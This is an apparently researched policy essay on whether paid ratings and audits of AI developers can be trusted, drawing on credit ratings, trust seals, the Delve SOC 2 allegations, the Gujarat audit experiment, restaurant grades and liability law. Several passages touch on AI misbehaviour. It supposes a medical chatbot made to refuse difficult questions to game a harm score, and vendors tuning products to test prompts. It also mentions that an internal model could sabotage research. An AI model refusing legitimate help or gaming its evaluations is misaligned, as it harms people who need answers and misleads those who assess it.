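*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed.

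Jiang and colleagues found that after companies became S&P's clients in 1974, its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was stronger, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had weaker finances. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before, or companies might have given it better information once they were clients. But better information would probably have changed the ratings of other bonds too.

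Competition between rating agencies can make their ratings less reliable. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined the late 1990s and early 2000s, when Fitch took market share from Moody's and S&P, by more in some industries than in others. Where Fitch grew most, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. More competition can reduce the future profit that an honest agency expects to earn, so it has less to lose by inflating its ratings.

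In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this result. They argue that Fitch may have grown in industries that differed in other ways. After allowing for those differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

It also seems to matter who pays the new competitor. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to cover it. S&P now risked embarrassment if a rival that took no fee from the company spotted trouble first. Public graders such as the Future of Life Institute might have a similar effect on AI assessors, although they can see much less of a developer's safety work than Egan-Jones could see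 of a company's finances.

The economists Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation is enough to keep ratings sound even when issuers pay for them. They think the real problem is that regulations rely on ratings. They accept that some distortion will always remain, because an issuer can keep quiet about a rating it doesn't like.

The two explanations are compatible. Regulatory reliance reduces *L* by tying customers to the agency, and issuer fees increase *G*. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a reputation changes over time with fee income, the probability of default and the competition to hire analysts. An agency could therefore be reliable for decades and then become less reliable in a boom, even if the same parties still pay it.

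At first, no such rules back a new AI certificate. This should help keep the assessor honest, unless large customers start to demand the certificate without reading the report it is based on.

### Websites with a seal of trust

Websites paid the privacy company TRUSTe for seals they could display to reassure visitors. The visitors, whom the seals were meant to protect, usually saw only a logo.

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified and uncertified sites from a list of more than half a million. It used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up for their mailing lists. SiteAdvisor marked a site as untrustworthy if, for example, its downloads contained spyware or it sent a lot of junk email. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with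 2.5% of those without one.

The difference remained when Edelman looked only at more complex commercial sites. This check was needed because commercial sites have more opportunities to misbehave than personal pages and are more likely to buy a seal. The likely reason for the difference is adverse selection. An honest shop with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a dishonest one gains a lot if it can get the seal without changing its behaviour. The Better Business Bureau certified far fewer sites, and those with its privacy seal were slightly more trustworthy than average.

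In fairness, TRUSTe's seal mainly concerned whether a site had a privacy policy and followed it. A site could share email addresses with advertisers and still meet that standard if its policy disclosed the sharing. The results therefore partly reflect a measurement problem, as when a SOC 2 report covers the wrong system.

TRUSTe's checks had gaps as well. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual reviews in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges. By then it had been selling seals for well over a decade, and the threat of exposure had not been enough to make it carry out all the reviews it had promised.

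### The Delve case

The market for SOC 2 reports is more recent and has the same weakness. In late December 2025, an anonymous email to hundreds of clients of Delve, a start-up that sold help with these reports, alleged that their draft reports had been left public and were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive replied that someone had mistakenly made public a document with links to drafts. He called the email's other claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

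In March 2026 a writer who identified as a client published a long analysis of the leaked files under a pseudonym. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, found the same awkward sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. One shared sentence doesn't make the reports 99.8% identical, and companies that prepare their reports with the same software could easily share a few sentences, or a few pages, for innocent reasons.

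The auditors' test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports in the files gave the same reasons for not testing certain controls: the client had no security incidents, did not significantly change its key staff and lost no customers during the audit period. Even if each client had a 98% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 190.

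DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without doing independent work. Some drafts contained test results and a favourable opinion before the client had described its systems. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

Delve denies wrongdoing. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. magazine. Delve also said that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final opinions. "We have never signed an audit report," it said, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). In an April 3 video, its founders called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

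The defence about templates would be good if auditors had replaced the standard text with their own findings before signing. DeepDelver says they didn't, and that the only addition in the final reports it compared with the drafts was the auditor's digital signature. An investigator could settle the matter by checking the auditors' working papers for evidence of testing.

The accusations had consequences long before anyone settled that question. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed Delve from its directory. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways", while Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave after a breakdown of trust, according to Hills. Several clients announced they were moving to competitors. Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and stopped using automation in its audit work, according to a summary of its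 statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

The allegations remain unproven, as the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights stresses. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a criminal charge, court ruling or professional disciplinary finding against Delve over them. The AICPA's guidance on identical SOC 2 reports doesn't name the company. The Journal of Accountancy says an audit firm that breaks professional standards in this way may have to change its procedures or let outsiders review its completed audits. The guidance applies to accountants, so it wouldn't by itself establish whether Delve had done anything wrong.

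DeepDelver also describes being a Delve customer, in an account that is unflattering to the writer's own company. Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped the price to $6,000 and included an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a security test. The writer's company had doubts but wanted to finish quickly, and it adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate. Many of its large customers never opened the resulting report. Others asked for supporting evidence, such as the security test results, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't provide it.

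If this account is accurate, only the careful customers imposed any consequences for the weak report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates could be liable, though the other customers may have assumed that the risk lay with the vendor or its auditor. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask who performed an audit and to be curious if dozens of companies all report no incidents.

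Customers of AI certificates will have to ask similar questions, particularly about schemes like AIUC's, in which one company has several roles. Delve's case also suggests that exposure can depend on luck, because outsiders could not compare hundreds of its clients' reports until the files leaked.

### What happened when the auditors in Gujarat changed paymasters

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors more honest. Many polluting factories there must get a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which measures their emissions and reports the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

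*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left it in place for the rest. In the first group, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

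The researchers sent their own teams to measure emissions at factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, and in many cases the auditors had probably not measured anything.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement probably came from the different incentives and not merely from the experiment attracting more honest people.

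Random assignment and central payment made *G* much smaller, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The repeat measurements raised *q*. But the researchers introduced these changes together and also raised the fee, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a pool might achieve little if nobody checked their work.

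Proposals to take the choice of AI assessor away from the developer rely on much the same logic, though some AI assessments would be harder to check by repeating them. A second team could rerun an attack test on the same version of an AI agent and compare the results. It would have more trouble checking a judgment that a developer's plans for catastrophic risks were adequate, because two honest experts might disagree.

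Factories in the group with the new audits also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close them down.

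## Whether a rating changes what developers do, and which harms it leaves out

Most AI developers, unlike the factories in Gujarat, have no regulator that could close them because of a bad rating. They will change what they do only if somebody who matters to them, such as a customer, insurer or investor, treats them worse because of it. Even then, they may find a cheaper way to improve the rating than making their products safer. The people who use the rating also may not care about harm to anyone else. These problems would remain even if every assessor were accurate and honest.

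### How a verdict could reach a developer

A better rating could bring in customers. AIUC's chief executive credits independent tests with helping Ada win a large contract, but that is one sale, described by the company that sells the tests. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, points out that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures. This suggests they think customers want to hear about safety, but doesn't show that customers will pay for it. Worried customers may also settle for an indemnity, a promise to cover their legal losses. Tomei and colleagues note that AI providers have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities. An indemnity reassures the customer without any change to the product, though it gives the provider a reason to avoid expensive lawsuits.

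Large customers can go further and refuse to buy without a rating or certificate. The trade body techUK says AI governance is starting to appear in contracts, but this doesn't show that any vendor has lost a contract over it. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in health and defence. Such purchasing rules, like requests for a SOC 2 report, give vendors little reason to exceed the minimum.

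Insurers could charge safer companies less. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs after their premiums rose. The owners also accepted higher deductibles, which lowered the premium without making the buildings safer. *Operational Agency* predicts that AI insurers will tie premiums to particular safety practices, as cyber insurers have done. Premiums are probably still too small for this to change much. At the prices AgentInsured reports, a mid-sized company pays at most $45,000 a year for $5 million of cover, so even a free policy would save it less than the salary of one safety engineer.

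Investors have much more money at stake. When SpaceX sought $20 billion from the bond market, cutting its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point would have saved it $20 million a year. But lenders would offer such a cut only if safer AI made repayment more likely. techUK's remark that investors now require assurance evidence is much weaker than Tang's finding that companies with better credit grades went on to borrow more cheaply.

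Employees might also respond to a rating. Kisgen (2012), in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*, suggests that people may demand higher pay to work for a company with a poor credit rating. AI researchers do sometimes leave companies over safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic. But Leike had seen OpenAI from the inside, so he didn't need a public rating. Outside applicants would learn more from one than current staff would.

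A developer may seek a good rating to protect its reputation. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a serious AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. (Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.) Each developer would bear only part of that damage, so each has too little reason to prevent it. A trusted rating might help, because the public could use it to tell careful developers from careless ones after an accident.

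### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

There is little hard evidence about AI, so other industries offer a better test. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to introduce hygiene cards, and in January 1998 inspectors began issuing them to every restaurant. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C. Each city in the county could decide whether restaurants had to display the card.

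*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Where restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more a year than a B. Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

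Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors may have become more generous. When the county changed its scoring method in July 1997, scores jumped by about 8 points, presumably without any change in the kitchens. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which they found had fallen 20% compared with the rest of California. Officials around the world cited the result when they introduced their own grades.

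Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found another explanation for the fall in illness. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by a single egg ranch, had struck Southern California a few years earlier and was fading when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where the policy had not changed, they found nearly the same "effect".

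Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles still fell significantly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have improved restaurants nearby. Such a spillover is possible, but it doesn't explain why illness had been falling for two years before the cards were introduced, or why it then fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles. The effect on health is doubtful. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, which remain good evidence that customers act on a simple public grade and businesses respond.

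How businesses respond to a rating depends on how the assessor awards points. In Los Angeles, inspectors deducted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 2 points for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with 88 points could therefore get an A, and perhaps $13,000 a year, by cleaning the toilet without correcting the food temperature.

The way a rating is presented also affects how customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online lowered customers' purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with others. A prominent warning lowered them by a further 9%. These figures measure intentions, not sales. But restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to get a second one, so some of them apparently acted on the first.

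### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and later for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Officials adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of danger that the data didn't include.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 sicker ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients, the rate falls to 2.9%, although the operations are no better. A perfect adjustment for how sick the patients are would remove this gain, but an imperfect one would leave some of it.

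In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested whether this happened, using records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends elsewhere. Bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, judged by how much hospital care they had needed in the year before. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, showed no such change, so the population itself had not become healthier.

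Hospitals performed more bypass operations after the report cards, but the extra operations went to healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Sicker heart attack patients did worse. Their rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and they had more repeat heart attacks. The report cards also led more of the sickest patients to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harms outweighed the benefits, at least in the short run.

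In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Hospital records support this, which matters because people may misreport their own conduct. Earlier studies had found dramatic improvements in New York, but most looked only at patients who had surgery, so they could not count the harm to patients whom surgeons had turned away.

An AI developer can choose its cases in a similar way. If an assessor measures how often a medical chatbot gives harmful answers, the developer can improve the result by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions. Most customers would hardly notice, but people with rare or serious conditions would lose the most. Vendors who choose the scope of their own certificates can also choose their cases.

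### Borrowing less to keep a grade

Companies also adjust their finances to protect their credit ratings. *Credit Ratings and Capital Structure* (Kisgen, 2006) found that companies close to an upgrade or a downgrade issued less debt, relative to shares, than companies in the middle of a grade. The difference was about 1% of a company's assets each year, according to a master's thesis, *The Impact of Credit Ratings on the Decision-making Process behind Capital Structures* (Gomes, 2020). Gomes repeated part of the analysis for 2001 to 2017 and found a difference of about 0.3%, mostly among companies close to a downgrade.

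Companies seem to care more about losing a grade than about gaining one. Kisgen (2009) found in *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* that companies cut their borrowing in the year after a downgrade but did not change it after an upgrade. Ford lost its investment-grade rating in 2005, and in 2010 it began to reduce its debt, partly to get the rating back.

All this looks like the response that supporters of AI ratings hope for, since a company with less debt is less likely to default. But companies also borrowed more when a change in the rating formula, rather than in their finances, lowered their calculated debts. In February 2006 Moody's changed how it counted pension shortfalls, leases and some other items when it calculated a company's debts. Kisgen looked at companies with pension shortfalls whose calculated debts fell sharply that year. In the following year, they issued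 more debt than similar companies without such a fall, by about 6% of their capital, and their assets grew by about 9% more.

Companies near the boundary between investment grade and junk reacted most, because many rules and contracts depend on that boundary. In many of Kisgen's tests, other companies did not react at all. If AI customers required a RiskRubric score of at least 75, a developer whose model scored 73 would have a strong reason to improve it. A developer whose model scored 90 would have little reason to, and one whose model scored 50 might give up on those customers.

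### When a better verdict means a safer product

Surgeons could improve their figures by choosing their patients, which took less effort than becoming better surgeons. Borrowers had fewer easy ways to improve their ratings without becoming less likely to default, because accountants audit their debts and those debts make default more likely. Whether an AI developer improves its product or games the measure will depend on which is easier, and that depends on how closely the measure tracks the harm.

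Suppose a better grade would earn an AI vendor $100,000. Fixing the weakness that the test is meant to detect would cost $200,000, and adjusting the product to the test's particular prompts would cost $20,000, so the vendor will adjust to the prompts. If the assessor keeps its prompts secret and changes them often, adjusting to them might cost $150,000, and the vendor will do neither. It will fix the weakness only if the grade is worth more than $200,000 and there is no cheaper way to get it. Stopping vendors from gaming the test makes the grade more accurate, but it makes products safer only if customers will pay enough for a better grade to cover the cost of the fix.

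Phillip Leslie, a researcher in the Los Angeles study, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that grading health insurers could cause a similar problem. Insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grade even where its criteria were not the best ones for them. He also doubted that one grade would mean the same thing to every customer, since some want the cheapest plan and others the best care. AI customers differ at least as much. A bank may want an agent that never acts without approval, while a games studio may find the same agent useless.

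### Have public grades changed frontier developers?

Meta is one possible case of a developer responding to a rating. It overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings between October 2024 and July 2025, and it published its first safety framework in February 2025. But at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, five months before SaferAI's first ratings, Meta and more than a dozen other companies had already promised to publish such frameworks. The timing therefore gives no good reason to think that the rating caused Meta to publish its framework, though it may have influenced what Meta wrote.

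Anthropic may have responded to METR's criticism in the spring of 2026. The updated version of METR's May review allowed for expected changes to Anthropic's risk report, and the review plausibly prompted those changes, since that report was the document it examined. However, METR gave a detailed critique rather than a grade, and the changes were to Anthropic's argument about its models, so they don't show that Anthropic changed its safeguards.

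Other developments suggest that ratings have little effect on what developers do. Anthropic and three other developers weakened or dropped their pledges to pause while outsiders were grading them on such pledges. The developers might have weakened their pledges further without the grades, but the grades evidently didn't stop them. xAI and Mistral continue to operate with F grades from the Future of Life Institute.

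The clearest sign that developers respond to ratings is the fall in successful attacks that AIUC reports during certification. But the vendors seeking certification were paying for it and could see which attacks had worked. A frontier developer with a poor public grade may learn only that seven experts thought poorly of its plans.

Better evidence may soon be available. Researchers could use Kisgen's method to compare developers whose RiskRubric grades fell because of its new excessive agency pillar with developers whose grades did not. If the first group then restricted their systems more than the second, the lower grade would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to test the systems another way, to check that developers had not merely learned to pass RiskRubric's test.

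### A safeguard that customers won't pay for

Suppose a safety practice costs a developer $4 million a year. It prevents $3 million of expected losses to customers and $20 million of external harm. For society as a whole, the practice is worth $19 million more than it costs.

Without a rating, customers can't tell whether the developer has adopted the practice, so they pay nothing extra for it. A perfect rating lets them tell, so they will pay up to $3 million more. The developer would still lose $1 million by adopting the practice, so it doesn't.

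The law could make up the difference by requiring the developer to compensate some of the strangers it harms. If courts make the developer pay for a quarter of the external harm, or $5 million, the practice becomes profitable. The table also shows the result if it pays only $2 million.

| Situation | Extra payments from customers | Liability avoided | Total benefit to the developer | Is it worth $4 million? |
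|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating or liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Perfect rating only | $3 million | $0 | $3 million | No |
| $2 million of liability only | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | No |
| Perfect rating and $2 million of liability | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $5 million of liability only | $0 | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Perfect rating and $5 million of liability | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million | Yes |

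A rating changes what a developer does only when the developer's liability is between $1 million and $4 million. Below that range, the rating isn't enough to persuade the developer to adopt the practice, and above it the developer would adopt the practice anyway. So ratings and liability can work well together, and a rating may allow fairly weak liability rules to succeed.

Customers might also care about strangers. In this example, they would have to value a dollar of harm to other people at more than five cents of their own money. Some customers surely do, as sales of fair-trade coffee suggest, but a purchasing department that has to justify every expense may not.

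### Damage larger than a developer's assets

Liability works only if the developer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that people who can't pay for all the damage they might cause will take too little care and do too many dangerous things. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the damage were $30,000. A power company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company could lose at most $100 million.

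The $20 million of external harm in the example is an average, and a rare disaster could account for all of it. Suppose the practice cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and courts would hold the developer liable for all the damage. A developer that could pay in full would save $20 million a year in expected liability. A developer with assets of $600 million would save only

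(0.002 − 0.001) × $600 million = $0.6 million

Including the $3 million from customers, the practice is worth $3.6 million to this developer, so the developer doesn't adopt it. Even with full liability and a perfect rating, it would adopt the practice only if it had more than $1 billion in assets.

The largest AI developers have far more than $1 billion in assets, but they could cause larger disasters. If an accident would do $2 trillion of damage, and the practice lowered its yearly chance by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit to strangers would be $20 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in assets would save only $0.5 million a year in expected liability. The law therefore gives developers the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, to prevent the worst disasters.

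Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a *negligence* rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, than under *strict liability*, where it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. In the example, the developer with $600 million expects to pay $1.2 million a year if it skips the practice. The practice halves that amount under strict liability, but removes it entirely under negligence if courts accept the practice as proper care. The total benefit is then $4.2 million, and the developer adopts the practice. But courts would have to decide what proper care means for a technology that changes every few months.

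Insurance could pay for damage the developer can't, but a developer in this position has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that someone with $30,000 in assets would never have borne. For a developer with $600 million that bought $20 billion of cover, the share would be 97%. Insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can check their precautions. Otherwise, it may make them less careful. Shavell (2005) therefore considers rules that would require people to hold enough assets or insurance before taking part in a dangerous activity.

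Trout similarly concludes that market pressure on AI developers adds to the effect of liability when products injure their buyers, but is weaker when a catastrophe would injure outsiders. Trout thinks a specialised insurer for the major developers could help, but doesn't expect one to form unless the law requires developers to buy insurance.

Liability can also discourage companies from learning about their own failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that insurers and their customers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers for limiting what they have to pay. After an incident, a company may keep its findings secret because a court could treat them as evidence of negligence. There are signs of this in cyber insurance. Secrecy may reduce the company's legal bill, but it prevents other companies from learning how to avoid the same accident.

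### Safeguards that protect customers and strangers

Supporters of private assessment can answer that the example separates customers from everyone else too neatly, because many safeguards protect both. The controls that stop an intruder from stealing customers' data can also prevent the theft of a dangerous model. An agent that resists malicious instructions is less likely to leak its owner's records or attack someone else's computers. If such a safeguard costs $4 million and saves customers $6 million, a good rating will give the developer enough reason to adopt it, and people who aren't customers will also be protected without paying for it.

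This is probably true of much ordinary security and reliability work, and it is the best reason to expect ratings to reduce wider risks. But customers will pay only for the protection they need themselves. Suppose the first month of testing a model costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of losses to customers and $5 million of harm to others. A second month costs the same and prevents another $0.5 million of losses to customers and $4 million of harm to others. The developer will test for only one month, because customers won't pay $1 million to avoid $0.5 million of losses.

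Some safeguards offer customers nothing, or make the product worse for them. A filter that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks protects the victims of those attacks. It may also block legitimate requests from security researchers, who would then prefer a competitor's model without the filter. Delaying a release to look for dangerous biological abilities makes customers wait months for the model, and almost none of them would notice a loss if the developer skipped this step.

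A company that chooses a safer model lowers the overall risk of a catastrophe only slightly, because most of the risk comes from what thousands of other customers buy and what other developers build. Each customer would therefore rather let the others pay for prevention, even though a large enough catastrophe would harm them all.

The argument fails completely for models that a developer uses only internally, because there are no customers to pay more for a safer one. Such a model could still sabotage the developer's research or help an employee carry out an attack.

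## What public rules could add to private assessment

A government could order an assessment of a model that a developer uses only internally and that has no customers to ask for one. It could also set rules for assessors. NPR reports that outside evaluators currently work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess.

Most proposals use one or more of four policies, none of which makes AI risk easier to measure. Governments can accredit assessors, which helps with competence and honesty. They can change who chooses and pays the assessor, which mainly helps with honesty. They can require assessments, which guarantees demand. They can also reward developers that get assessed, through government purchasing or a *safe harbour*, a legal rule that reduces a company's liability if it meets a stated condition.

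### Accrediting the assessors

Almost anyone can set up as an AI assessor. The UK government counted more than 524 British AI assurance companies in 2024, with about 12,500 employees, but said the quality of the companies' work was unclear. It cited a report finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to start with individuals, because certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. That caution is fair, but even a well-qualified auditor will get unreliable results from a bad test. The government therefore also promised an £11 million fund for new assessment methods, due to open in spring 2026.

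Formal approval can be slow and expensive. The roadmap mentions the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI assessor that had to wait a year for approval of each new test would always be using tests designed for the problems of a year earlier.

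Accreditation also needs follow-up, because an assessor can do good work until it is accredited and then cut corners. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The best evidence for this idea is Liu's finding that data breaches became less common among an audit firm's clients after the board first inspected the firm.

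The usual objection is *capture*, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The people who know enough to inspect AI auditors will often have worked for them, or hope to. This has happened in accounting, where KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Former board employees hired by KPMG helped it get the information. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. The same could apply to inspectors, though long waits would exclude some of the few people qualified for the job.

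### Changing who chooses and pays

The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them, at least if someone also checks their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit.

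Neutral assignment of auditors would remove the developer's power to reward a lenient auditor with another contract, and would largely prevent developers from shopping around for a favourable verdict. But because the scheme is opt-in, the developers with the most to hide could stay out and keep choosing their own auditors. Their absence would be informative only if customers or regulators noticed it and cared. Neutral assignment also works best when there are many capable auditors, but few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth.

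An assessor may depend on a developer for more than its fee. When METR investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A central fund that paid only auditors' salaries would not remove this kind of dependence.

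California has chosen a weaker rule in SB 813, whose final text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Approved assessors may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This bars a developer from paying only if it passes, but the rule doesn't stop a developer that fails from hiring a different assessor the next year.

### Requiring an assessment

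Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to make hiring decisions, or to help substantially with them, to have the tools audited for bias and publish the results. But employers don't have to act on what the audits find, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In December 2025, the state comptroller found significant gaps in enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

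Requiring companies to be audited can create plenty of customers for auditors without making anyone safer. It can even make the verdicts worse, because companies that need a verdict to comply with a rule will keep buying it whether or not it is accurate, as happened with credit ratings.

Requirements are also harder on small firms, because much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $50,000 audit would take 5% of a start-up's annual revenue of $1 million, but 0.0001% of a large company's $50 billion. Large developers might therefore welcome a rule that puts a heavier burden on their smaller competitors.

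Illinois tried to avoid this problem with SB 315, which applies only to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. The bill requires them to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. The auditor would get access to all the material it needs. State officials could see the full report, and the public would get a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the legislature had passed it by July 2026 and the governor had signalled that he would sign it. However, developers would write the plans themselves, so they could make compliance easy by keeping the plans vague.

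California's legislature has repeatedly considered similar requirements, but by July 2026 the state had not enacted any general requirement for independent AI audits. The committee's analysis lists several bills that lost their audit rules before they passed, including the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Another, on chatbots for children, lost its audit rule and was then vetoed. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, which may well be true, but auditors have little reason to build one until somebody needs their services.

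The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and exam grading, to show that their systems meet the law before selling them, a process called *conformity assessment*. In most of these areas, providers assess themselves. For some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, they may need approval from a *notified body*, an assessor that a national authority has designated. The provider chooses and pays the notified body.

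Biometric Update reports that the EU has postponed the start of these requirements from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Notified bodies won't certify frontier models themselves, because the European Commission supervises their developers directly.

### Rewarding an assessment

Governments are large customers, so they could create demand for assessments by refusing to buy AI that hasn't been assessed. Brundage and colleagues also want government contracts to require frontier developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which many ordinary policies are starting to exclude. That would give insurers a reason to examine the developers. But purchasing rules can become a formality, as SOC 2 has for many buyers, and a developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore them.

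A safe harbour could reach more developers. An early draft of SB 813 would have made certification a defence against claims that an AI system had caused injury or property damage. A later draft would have created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. The legislature dropped both provisions, and under the law it passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

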